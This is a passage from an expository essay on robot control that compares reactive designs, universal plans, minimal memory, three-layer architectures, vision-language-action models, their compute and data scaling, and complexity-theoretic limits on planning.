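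He applies the same method to Polly's route-finding. A conventional planner would search all the positions the robot could occupy, but the robot makes real choices only where corridors meet, so the search can be limited to the junctions. Since the corridors form a grid of four junctions by two, even that search is unnecessary, and Polly can go north when its goal is to the north. It doesn't have to store its current direction, because it is already facing that way. The rule of heading toward the goal would fail in a building where the way north begins with a detour to the south, and Polly would need a planner there.

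Polly needs little prediction because Horswill had worked out in advance which shortcuts were safe on his floor of the building. That knowledge is in the design, and Horswill remarks that the flat floor would appear nowhere in the program, except perhaps in a comment. Polly cannot detect when the knowledge stops being true, which is the approach's main weakness in unfamiliar settings. A robot could carry several such methods and switch between them, as Horswill suggests, but it would need enough information to tell which one applies.

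### The dispute over universal plans

Polly's rules cover the situations that come up in one laboratory, but Marcel Schoppers wanted to cover every situation. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a universal plan, a single structure that compactly represents every ordinary plan for reaching a goal. A planning program builds it beforehand from descriptions of what each action does. While acting, the robot only checks which situation it is in and looks up the reaction. If the child pushes a chair into its path, the robot doesn't have to make a new plan, because the universal plan already includes a reaction to a blocked path. Schoppers's thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), contrasts this approach with committing to a particular course of events.

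Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that universal plans would be far too large. Suppose 30 yes-or-no conditions describe the kitchen, such as whether the pan is hot, whether the floor is wet, and whether someone is within a metre. A plain table then needs an entry for each of the $2^{30}$ possible situations, or about 1.07 billion entries. A modern computer could store that many, but every extra condition doubles the number, so 60 conditions would require more than a billion billion.

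David Chapman replied in the same year that a robot can exploit regularities in the world, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each situation. Suppose the robot has a list of rules in order of priority. The first is to level the pan if it is tilting, which fills in half the table, about 537 million entries. The second is to stop if someone is within a metre, which fills in half of what remains. Thirty such rules and a default action cover all 1.07 billion situations.

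Ginsberg is right about tables in general. If the robot has only two actions, there are $2^{2^{30}}$ different tables. A description that is $m$ bits long can single out at most $2^m$ of them, so most of these tables can't be stored in much less than a billion bits. But a robot doesn't need arbitrary tables, and whether the useful ones are small depends on how regular its surroundings are, which can't be determined by counting tables. Compression also makes the robot less reliable, because each rule has to be right in an enormous number of situations that nobody has looked at. For example, "Stop if someone is within a metre" is usually a sensible rule, but a robot that follows it could block someone trying to get past it to escape a fire.

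The difficulty is making a universal plan both small and fast. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* points out that complete universal plans become trivial to construct if we drop the limit on either their size or their computing time. A robot with unlimited space can store the whole table, and one with unlimited time can work out a new plan at every step, though this brings back the computation that universal plans were supposed to avoid.

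Gat adds two objections that apply however small the lookup table is. A robot often can't tell which situation it is in, especially when something unexpected happens. A lookup table indexed by the present situation also leaves out what happened earlier, such as the child going behind the table. A reactive robot therefore needs some memory, which raises the question of how little is enough.

### The smallest sufficient robot brain

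In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) formalize this question. They divide the world into two systems. The external system $(X, U, f)$ is the robot's body and surroundings, where $X$ is the set of states, $U$ is the set of actions, and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$. The internal system $(\mathcal{I}, Y, \phi)$ is the robot's "brain", where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of memory states, $Y$ is the set of possible sensor readings, and $\phi(\iota,y)$ is the memory state that follows when the robot receives reading $y$ in memory state $\iota$.

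A sensor function $h$ and a policy $\pi$ connect the two systems. In each cycle,

$$\iota' = \phi(\iota, h(x)), \qquad x' = f(x, \pi(\iota'))$$

The robot takes a reading, updates its memory and acts on the result.

The largest useful memory would hold the robot's entire history of actions and readings. A smaller one sorts histories into groups and stores only the name of the group. Let $\kappa(\eta)$ be the group of history $\eta$. The grouping is sufficient if, for any two histories and any next action $u$ and reading $y$,

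$$\kappa(\eta)=\kappa(\eta') \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(\eta,u,y)=\kappa(\eta',u,y)$$

The robot can then update the group without looking back at the history. It does this after the reading has arrived, so a sufficient memory doesn't have to predict the reading. A sufficient grouping is minimal if merging any of its groups would either lose a distinction the task requires or make the grouping insufficient. Sakcak and colleagues cite a proof that the minimal grouping for a given set of required distinctions is unique, apart from the names of the groups.

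One of their examples is a ring-shaped room divided by coloured gates into regions, each with one red gate and one green gate. An observer gets a colour reading each time the robot crosses a gate, and must say whether the robot has kept going the same way round. The colours alternate if it has, but if the robot enters a region through the red gate and goes back out the same way, the observer gets red twice in a row.

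It might seem that the observer could store just one fact, whether the robot has been consistent so far. But suppose the history is red, green, and the next reading is green. The robot has turned back. If the history is red, green, red, and the next reading is green, the robot is still going the same way. Both histories were in the group "consistent so far", and the same reading puts them in different groups, so this grouping is not sufficient. The minimal one has four states:

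| Present state | After a red reading | After a green reading |
|---|---|---|
| No gate crossed yet | Last gate red | Last gate green |
| Last gate red | Turned back | Last gate green |
| Last gate green | Last gate red | Turned back |
| Turned back | Turned back | Turned back |

No two states can be merged. "Turned back" has to stay separate because it gives a different answer from the other three. For any two of those three, some colour leads to "turned back" from one but not from the other. Twenty crossings can produce more than a million colour sequences, and the observer handles all of them with four states, or two bits of memory.

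A robot that has to keep itself going the same way needs even less. Sakcak and colleagues give it one action that makes it bounce around the region until it passes through the green gate, and another that does the same for the red gate. After a red reading it heads for green, and after a green reading it heads for red. "Turned back" never occurs under this policy, so three states are enough. The robot doesn't know where it is, how many gates there are or what its next movement will lead to.

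This is the strongest support for Brooks's view, since it proves that some tasks need no world model. But the proof depends on the rule about gate colours and assumes that a bouncing robot eventually hits every part of the boundary. The proof sets no limit on how long that takes. Sakcak and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only whether a policy succeeds, not how well, and that finding the minimal system remains an open algorithmic problem.

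### What happens as tasks and settings multiply

If the observer at the gates must answer a second question, the minimum number of states can grow but can't shrink, because a memory that is enough to answer both questions is enough to answer either one. Asking whether the robot has crossed any gate adds no states, since the existing four already show this. But if the observer must also say whether the number of crossings is even, every state except the first splits in two, and the minimum rises from four to seven. Each further unrelated question can roughly double it.

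Another example from Sakcak and colleagues shows how much a robot's memory needs depend on its task. A robot starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor of unknown size and has a sensor that reports when a wall blocks it. To reach the other end, it goes right until it is blocked and then goes up. It only has to remember whether it has been blocked yet, however long the corridor is. To report the corridor's size, it has to count its steps. If each arm can have any of ten lengths, there are 100 possible answers, so the robot needs at least 100 memory states.

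A household robot needs only 30 bits to store thirty unrelated yes-or-no facts, but those facts produce about a billion possible memory states, and the robot's policy needs the right action for each one. This is the universal-plans problem again. If the robot must reach every goal made up of long chains of sub-goals, the theorem in the previous section applies, and its policy must contain a world model. Brooks's view is compatible with the theorem because a robot with a few fixed tasks may need almost no model, and the amount of information it needs grows as its tasks become more varied.

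New settings can cause a robot more trouble than new tasks. Suppose one region of the ring has two red gates. The robot reads red, red whether it goes straight through the region or turns back, so at that moment it cannot tell which it did, no matter how much memory it has. It would need another sensor, such as a compass.

### Three-layer architectures

By the early 1990s, at least three groups of roboticists had independently reached much the same compromise between Brooks's approach and sense-plan-act. Gat, who led one of these efforts, describes three components that run at the same time. The controller links sensors to motors in a fast loop and stores almost nothing. The sequencer stores a record of past events and uses it to select which behaviour the controller should run next. The deliberator makes predictions and plans, and may take so long that the robot changes behaviour several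 times before the deliberator produces a result.

In the kitchen, the controller would keep the pan level and stop the robot when something came close. The sequencer would record that the child had gone behind the table and switch the robot to a slower walk. The deliberator would plan a route to the sink. Because no one can build behaviours that never fail, Gat also requires the controller to detect its own failures so that the slower layers can respond.

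His robot Alfred shows how little each layer may need. Alfred was 12 inches wide and had twelve sonars, a small onboard computer and an Apple laptop on top. Its basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code. At a robot contest in 1993, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it to a given place, starting from an unknown position. Alfred followed the walls, remembered the sequence of turns, and compared this with its map until only one position fitted. It then planned its routes by trying every possibility, which was feasible because the maze was small. It was the only robot to complete the event. However, the task was a planning problem in a maze where nothing unexpected happened. Alfred had a complete and accurate map, and people had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby.

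Brooks thought that adding a reactive layer to a planner improved performance a little but only postponed the point at which the limits of the reasoning system would show. This seems a fair criticism of the planner, which still needs a good model. But it is not an argument for doing without a planner, because a robot with only reflexes can't choose between two routes when the difference between them shows only later. Gat similarly says that planning isn't sufficient for intelligent behaviour, but that this doesn't make it unnecessary.

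The three-layer design has a harder problem, because it gives prediction to the slowest component. In the example at the start, the robot had to foresee a collision with a running child about a second ahead. A planner that takes several seconds is too slow for that, and a controller that reacts only to present readings responds too late. Alfred's controller did make a small prediction of its own. When a sonar reading suggested that the wall beside the robot had suddenly vanished, the controller treated the wall as still there and kept to its last good heading for up to two metres. This prediction had a very short horizon and took little enough computation to run inside the fast loop.

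## The view that computation in training can replace computation while acting

Like Schoppers, people who hold the third view want to settle a robot's reactions in advance, but they train a network instead of using a planning program. Engineers record people or robots doing a great many tasks, then use the recordings to train the network to produce movements that suit what the cameras show. In the kitchen, the robot then only runs the network and doesn't search through possible futures.

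### From images and an instruction to a movement

The usual policy of this kind is a vision-language-action model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, explain that engineers start with a vision-language model, a network that can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The result keeps much of the original network's knowledge, so the robot may recognise a ladle even if no robot in the recordings ever held one. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write such a policy as

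$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid h_t, c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of what the robot has sensed and done, $c$ is the task, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output $a_{t:t+H}$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.

Suppose the instruction is "take the pan to the sink". The network divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that later layers can process. Three cameras at a common resolution give 768 tokens, and the instruction adds a few more. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, which lets the network link the patches that show a handle with the word "pan". The last part of the network outputs the chunk, which might be the arm positions for the next half second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and starts again.

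Designs differ in how they produce the chunk. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the range of each movement coordinate into 256 steps and outputs the step numbers one at a time, much as a chatbot outputs words. In π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, a small part of the network starts from random numbers and shifts the whole chunk toward a plausible movement in ten passes. If half of the demonstrators carried the pan past the child on her left and half on her right, a network that output the average would steer straight at her, but one that starts from random numbers can produce a path on one side or the other.

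According to Hou and colleagues, chunks make movements more coherent and limit compounding errors, in which a small mistake puts the robot in a position the recordings don't cover and it then makes a bigger one. But the robot doesn't respond to anything new until it computes the next chunk. *π0* (Black and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that receive 50 commands a second and carry out 25 commands between observations. In that half second, the running child from our example covers a metre.

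Some of these policies also have no memory, which Gat saw as a weakness of universal plans. Hou and colleagues define a policy that uses only the current observation, and Mehta and colleagues treat this kind of policy as a special case of their formula.

### How practice could do the work of planning

Someone carrying hot oil turns the handle inward several steps before a narrow doorway. She does it because she foresees the doorway, but the recording contains only images and movements. In imitation learning, engineers adjust the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, by maximising

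$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*_{t:t+H}\mid h_t,c)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is what the demonstrator did. If this works, the network turns the handle at the right moment without computing a forecast of the doorway. The demonstrator's foresight has gone into the parameters. Generalist, a company that trains robot models, describes physical common sense in these terms, as "an intuition of physics, compiled into reflex and muscle memory".

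However, the network learns only the foresight that shows up in the recordings. A careful cook almost never lets a child get within reach of the oil, so there is little footage of what happens when one does or how to recover. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *LDA-1B* that imitating experts discards what more varied recordings show about how things respond to actions. Their own model has 1.6 billion parameters and learned from more than 30,000 hours of mixed recordings. Hou and colleagues add that purely reactive models often struggle with long tasks.

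### What current robots compute while acting

Several well-known models have published sizes and speeds. RT-2 ran in a data centre and sent its commands over a network. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, runs on a desktop graphics card. Two models from 2025, Helix from the robotics company Figure AI and GR00T N1 from the chip maker Nvidia, each pair a large, slow network with a small, fast one.

| Model | Parameters | New outputs from the large network per second | Commands to the robot per second |
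|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (largest version) | 55 billion | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | about 6 | about 6 |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | about 2 | 50 |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion in total | 10 | 120 |
| Helix | 7 billion, plus 80 million in the fast network | 7–9 | 200 |

In Helix, the large network interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a list of numbers to the small one, which turns it into joint movements. This resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, except that training produces both parts and nobody programs the messages between them. The small network also receives camera images, so it can respond before the large one has finished. The running child moves about 25 centimetres between two outputs of the large network but only 1 centimetre between two commands from the small one. The small network's faster response helps only if its 80 million parameters are enough to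 recognise that the child matters.

All of this has to run on a battery. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, draws between 40 and 130 watts. At 130 watts, the computer alone would drain a humanoid robot's battery in about six hours if the battery held 800 watt-hours.

### One budget, and two estimates for the brain

Take a policy of three billion parameters, about the size of π0, that processes 1,000 tokens in each pass. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a pass takes

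$$3\times10^{9}\;\times\;1{,}000\;\times\;2 \;=\; 6\times10^{12}$$

operations. At ten passes a second, this comes to $6\times10^{13}$ operations a second. Thor's peak is about $5\times10^{14}$ eight-bit operations a second, eight times as many, although real programs rarely get near the peak.

The computer must also fetch the parameters from memory. At one byte each, that is 3 gigabytes per pass, or 30 gigabytes a second at ten passes a second, well within the 273 gigabytes a second that Thor's memory can supply. If the network had to output a chunk of 25 movements, with seven numbers each, one number at a time, it would have to fetch all its parameters 175 times, and the chunk would take about two seconds. This is a good reason to produce the whole chunk at once, as π0 does.

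Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI systems, estimates that training π0 took $6.1\times10^{22}$ operations. A robot performing $6\times10^{13}$ operations a second would need 32 years to do as many. Engineers train the network once, and every robot that runs a copy benefits.

*When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power, which we can compare with the budget. The estimate starts with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take $10^9$ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$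 instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling by size assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared several methods of estimating the answer. One counts the signals between nerve cells. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections, each of which receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Another method extends Moravec's, comparing parts of the visual system with artificial networks that do similar work. A third relies on physics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts are enough for at most about $7\times10^{21}$ erasures a second.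 Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that more than $10^{21}$ are unlikely to be needed.

So the robot's available computation is a little over half of Moravec's figure and within the range from Carlsmith's count of signals. Robots with this much computation still fail at chores that a ten-year-old can do. This is consistent with both estimates, which concern how fast a computer would have to be if somebody had the right program for it, a condition Carlsmith states explicitly. A computer that only multiplies random numbers $10^{15}$ times a second is fast enough, but that program can't make a robot lift a spoon.

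A robot and a brain that do the same total amount of computation can also store very different amounts of information. Each of the robot's three billion parameters takes part in 20,000 operations a second. The brain has at least 30,000 times as many connections as the robot has parameters, and on Carlsmith's figures each connection handles at most about one signal a second. If a connection stores roughly as much information as a parameter, the brain has learned far more than the robot and uses each piece far less often. The onboard computer could become a limit after all, because at ten passes a second Thor's memory can deliver no more than about 27 billion one-byte parameters per pass. A robot that needed much more stored knowledge would have to consult it less often or over a network link.

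### What more training buys in driving

If onboard computation is not the main shortage, it matters how much more training improves a policy. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, is the most detailed study. It covers 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, trained on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives the map, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of road users' movements, and predicts how eight of them will move over the next 11 seconds.

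The researchers fitted the prediction error of the best model at each level of training computation $C$ with

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain however much computation they added. To get the best results from ten times the computation, they would need a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. For the same training computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

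The curve fitted the data much better with the constant $L_\infty$ than without it. People's unpredictability may cause some of the error that $L_\infty$ represents, and no amount of training could remove that part. Baniodeh and colleagues more strongly suspect other causes, including the limited amount of data, the overlap between their examples and the coarse scene descriptions given to the models.

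They also tested whether better forecasts lead to better driving. They adapted the models to steer a car through 30-second simulations in which some of the other road users could react to it. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose. The result is valuable because earlier comparisons between different designs had found that good forecasters were not always good drivers. But the failure count mixes collisions with timid driving, so we can't work out the crash rate from it. The training budgets also differed by a factor of only a few hundred, which the researchers say is too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance.

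### Hours of human experience

Household robots don't yet collect data on Waymo's scale, so their makers record people instead. Waymo's study gives this some support. Models that had never trained on the test car's own movements still predicted them fairly well, and ten miles of watching other road users were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's driver. (The same cars made all the recordings, which probably helped.)

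Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 on training with 270,000 hours of manual work in homes, warehouses and workplaces. People recorded it with wearable devices. The company then trained each version of the model briefly on particular tasks and fitted the error in predicting the next movement with

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

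where $D$ is the amount of data from the first stage, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the task. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with six or seven billion kept getting better. The formula has no counterpart to Waymo's $L_\infty$, so it implies that the error would vanish with enough data. That can't hold indefinitely. When two demonstrators pass the child on different sides, no network can predict both from the same image.

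Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours of data. It reports average success rates of 19% for models without the general training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, after about an hour of robot data for each task. These averages match those for the three tasks for which it publishes separate figures: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The improvement doesn't measure the effect of data alone, because GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own trials, and new techniques for running the model.

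A robot that succeeded 99% of the time and carried a pan of hot oil three times a day would fail about once a month. GEN-1's longest published run, 1,800 blocks packed in a row, is better evidence than an average, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of one in 600, and carrying the pan requires a rate of about one in 109,000.

The largest experiment so far is Dyna-2. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained the model on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, with no robot recordings at the first stage. According to a summary of the technical report that gmagazine carried, the company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. It tested them on recordings from 39 robot tasks before they had seen any robot data, and fitted the error in predicting the robot's movements with

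$$\text{error}=0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$$

where $D$ is in hours. Ten times the data cuts this error by about 15%, and halving it would take about 17,000 times the data. Training included predicting future video, but the model generates none while acting.

Dyna then gave each version up to ten hours of robot practice on each of 14 tasks. The average scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, so modest reductions in prediction error can go with large gains in performance. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, every version up to 100,000 hours scored 0% and the million-hour version scored 90%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the earlier scores, although the company says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably". Each curve also has only four points, so many other formulas would fit about as well.

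*A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, notes that Dyna ran and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, since 27 of the 39 tasks come from a public dataset.

Several other groups have found similar trends over smaller ranges. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that error falls by roughly the same amount each time the hours of video double, both on tasks the robot trained on and on new ones. *Motus2* (2026) finds the same pattern for video from paired cameras, and *UniWAM* (2026) claims it for a roughly equal mixture of human and robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) and *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) measured task success.

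| Work | Hours of human data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | 100–5,000 | Error after robot training | Falls steadily with the logarithm of hours |
| *Motus2* | 2,000–20,000 | Error on unseen human movements | Falls steadily with the logarithm of hours |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100–10,000 | Success rate | Rises from 71.2% to 80.0% |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | about 5,300–53,000 | Score on real-robot tasks | Rises without levelling off |
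| Dyna Robotics | 1,000–1,000,000 | Average score on 14 tasks | Rises from 20% to 53% |

Separate groups agree, encouragingly, that more training data helps, but the gains in *Open-HumanWAM* were small. Its model succeeded 69.5% of the time without any human video, and each tenfold increase in video from 100 hours onward added about 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about 200 million hours. This extrapolation is crude, because the gains must shrink as success approaches 100%, and better methods could change the trend, as they seem to have done for GEN-1. Still, it suggests that adding more of the same video is a slow way to remove the last failures.

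### Whether computation or data holds robots back

Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1% of the training computation of leading AI models in other fields, and concludes that computation doesn't seem to be what holds them back. Eventual's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* agrees and argues that the shortage is data. It quotes Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind, who says that data on physical interaction is still limited and far smaller than the internet. (Eventual sells data-processing software, so it has an interest in this answer.) Generalist, by contrast, announced with GEN-0 that robotics is no longer limited by data, since it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. According to humanoid.guide's *Compute Is Destiny* (2026), four AI developers on a conference panel in 2026 also disagreed about the main limit,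 variously naming computation, network design, energy and synthetic data.

Epoch's comparison shows that companies could afford more computation, but it doesn't show that more computation would be wasted. In Generalist's experiments, extra training was of little use to a model that was too small, so the shortages of data and computation depended on each other. Computation can also produce some of the missing data. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies and transferred it to real robots without further training.

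Counting hours also treats all recordings as equally useful. *Ego Guidance* (2026) applied two quality filters to a large collection of first-person video, and only about a quarter of the footage passed both. Choosing clips that showed hands at work helped more than adding unfiltered video. Generalist likewise says that quality and variety matter more than volume. For the robot with the pan, the most valuable footage would show children running toward hot oil, which nobody can set out to film. Data therefore seems to be the tighter limit for rare dangers, even if Generalist is right about folding boxes.

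### How far training can stand in for search

Waymo's researchers also varied how much computation their models used while forecasting. They had three models of different sizes each generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for a scene, then grouped these into six forecasts. More samples gave better forecasts, so a small model that sampled heavily could match a larger one that sampled lightly. The gains shrank as samples increased, and past a certain point the larger model gave better forecasts for the same computation while acting. Computation in training and computation while acting can therefore replace each other only over a limited range.

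The policy that steered the simulated car also considered many options before acting. Ten times a second, it generated 128 candidate paths, chose one that lay close to the rest while making good progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. For a model of the largest size in the study, this would take roughly $5\times10^{12}$ operations a second, about a twelfth of the computation we allotted to our robot's single-pass policy. It takes so little because the model is small and processes the scene only once per decision. The figure excludes the separate software that had already turned the sensor readings into a list of road users. A robot that gets a compact description of its surroundings can therefore consider many possibilities with little computation, and training a purely reactive policy may save less computation than it seems.

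Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a car should generate more samples in a complicated scene than on an empty road. It would then need a quick way to tell which scenes are complicated, and a kitchen can look simple when a child is hidden behind the table.

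## The view that prediction has hard limits and computation must be rationed

People who hold the fourth view think every robot must ration its computation, much as Waymo's researchers suggest a car should. A partially observable Markov decision process defines the best policy, but they argue that no robot could find that policy in time for realistic tasks, so engineers should ask how a robot can best use the computation it has.

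### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Suppose 60 yes-or-no conditions describe a kitchen, and a robot must find out whether any sequence of actions would get the pan into the sink. If the robot is given a plan, it can check it one step at a time. Checking is in the class P, which contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If every solvable task had a short plan, finding out whether a plan exists would be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find.

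But some tasks have no short plan. Sixty conditions allow about $10^{18}$ states, and the shortest plan may pass through nearly all of them. A computer can still determine whether a plan exists using very little memory. To find out whether $N$ steps can lead from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether $N/2$ steps can lead there and $N/2$ more can lead onward. After 60 halvings, each check covers a single action. The computer stores only about 60 halfway states of 60 bits each, but trying all the combinations would take far longer than the age of the universe.

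PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of these are called PSPACE-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

### Planning with complete information

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that the kitchen question is PSPACE-complete in general. He assumed the robot knows the initial state exactly, its actions never fail, and a plan of any length will do. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and two postconditions (what the action changes). Taking the lid off the pan has two of each. Beforehand, the robot's hand must be empty and the lid must be on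 the pan, and the action makes both conditions false.

In the proof, Bylander represents a computer's operation as a planning problem. Some conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, others record which cell the computer is reading, and three actions reproduce each step of its program. A planner that could quickly solve every problem of this form could therefore quickly determine whether a given program with limited memory will accept its input. Bylander points out that the result holds for any type of planner, so it applies to reactive planners too.

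Planning can be done in polynomial time only under severe restrictions, such as when each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. Some intermediate cases are still open. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study the case where each action has one precondition and one effect. Finding a plan is then at least as hard as any problem in NP, but nobody knows whether it is harder.

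Planning how a robot should move is also hard. LaValle's *Lower bounds for motion planning* (2020) recounts that John Reif proved in 1979 that motion planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. His proof uses a robot with many dangling parts that must move through a system of tunnels. John Canny later showed that the problem is also in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes from letting the number of joints grow without limit. For any fixed number there is a polynomial-time method, but LaValle says this has no practical value, because the same reasoning covers robots with up to $2^{1000}$ dimensions of movement.

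Fixing the number of joints doesn't help in the same way when the obstacles move. Reif and Sharir proved in *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* that avoiding moving obstacles in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard for a body with a speed limit, even if it can move in only a few ways. The robot in their problem knows every obstacle's path in advance, so even a perfect forecast of where everyone in the kitchen will walk could leave a robot with a hard computation.

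### Planning with incomplete information

Partial observability makes planning harder because the best action can depend on everything the robot has sensed so far. If the camera software distinguishes only ten kinds of image, a complete ten-step plan must specify an action for each of about 1.1 billion possible histories.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that if the robot always observes the true state, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. However, a kitchen described by 60 true-or-false conditions already has about $10^{18}$ states. If the robot can observe the state only partially and plans over a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

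They also show that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no general way to carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while acting. If so, training can't always replace computation while acting when the policy has to be optimal, which bears on the third view. But the result doesn't rule out a trained network that is very good, though not optimal, at carrying pans in ordinary kitchens.

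Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that with an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a policy with a given level of performance exists. No program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. This holds whether or not the problem discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

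Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that, with discounting, a program can approximate the best achievable total as closely as anyone likes, because distant rewards count for so little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total. Without discounting, no program can always tell whether the robot's best chance of eventually reaching a goal is above two thirds or below one third. But a program can always approximate the robot's best chance of staying out of a bad state forever, which is encouraging for safety.

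Fijalkow and colleagues also prove that a program can approximate a robot's chance of reaching a goal if the robot, once it knows the full state, never loses track of it. For example, a robot meets this condition if it can see everything in the room but doesn't know which of ten kinds of stove it is using. The condition fails if a child moves while out of sight, because the child could be in any of several new places and the robot would see the same empty floor.

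Even when approximation is possible, it can be slow. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete in problems where the robot is certain to learn the full state eventually. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case.

Undecidability matters little for a single trip to the sink, because the trip ends within a minute or so and a program could in principle try every plan within that finite horizon. The PSPACE results are more relevant to household robots, because they show that trying every plan may take too much computation to be practical.

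### What worst-case results leave open

A worst-case result means that no known method is fast on every problem of a certain form, but the hard problems may still be rare. The ones in these proofs are built to simulate computers or contain contrived tunnels, and a robot is unlikely to encounter either in a kitchen. LaValle recommends either defining narrower problems that exclude such constructions or accepting algorithms with weaker guarantees. Bylander says he showed in other work that most planning problems are easy to solve under certain assumptions about how they arise.

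Finding an acceptable plan can also be much easier than finding the best one. Suppose a robot has to rearrange 20 plates from one set of stacks into another. If there is room on the counter, it can spread out all the plates and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 40 moves and almost no planning. Finding the fewest moves is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

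On the usual assumptions, these theorems therefore rule out a robot that always finds the best action quickly, but not one that quickly finds good actions in almost every kitchen. However, a robot carrying hot oil must fail no more than about once in 109,000 trips, and complexity theory doesn't show whether hard cases occur more often than that.

### Limits on the horizon

Branching is the simplest limit on how far ahead a robot can plan. If it has 30 possible actions at each step, then over ten steps there are $30^{10}$, or about $6\times10^{14}$, possible sequences. At ten steps a second, ten steps cover only the one second of warning our robot needed for the running child. If scoring each sequence took one pass through the network, at ten passes a second, the robot would need almost two million years to score them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could plan only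 about two steps further.

These numbers apply only to a robot that checks every possible sequence of actions. Many sequences lead to the same position, so a planner can merge them. Waymo's policy steered its simulated car using 128 candidate paths at a time. Branching rules out exhaustive search, but a good sample of paths may be enough.

Faster computers don't remove a second limit, sensitivity to initial conditions. In some systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens after

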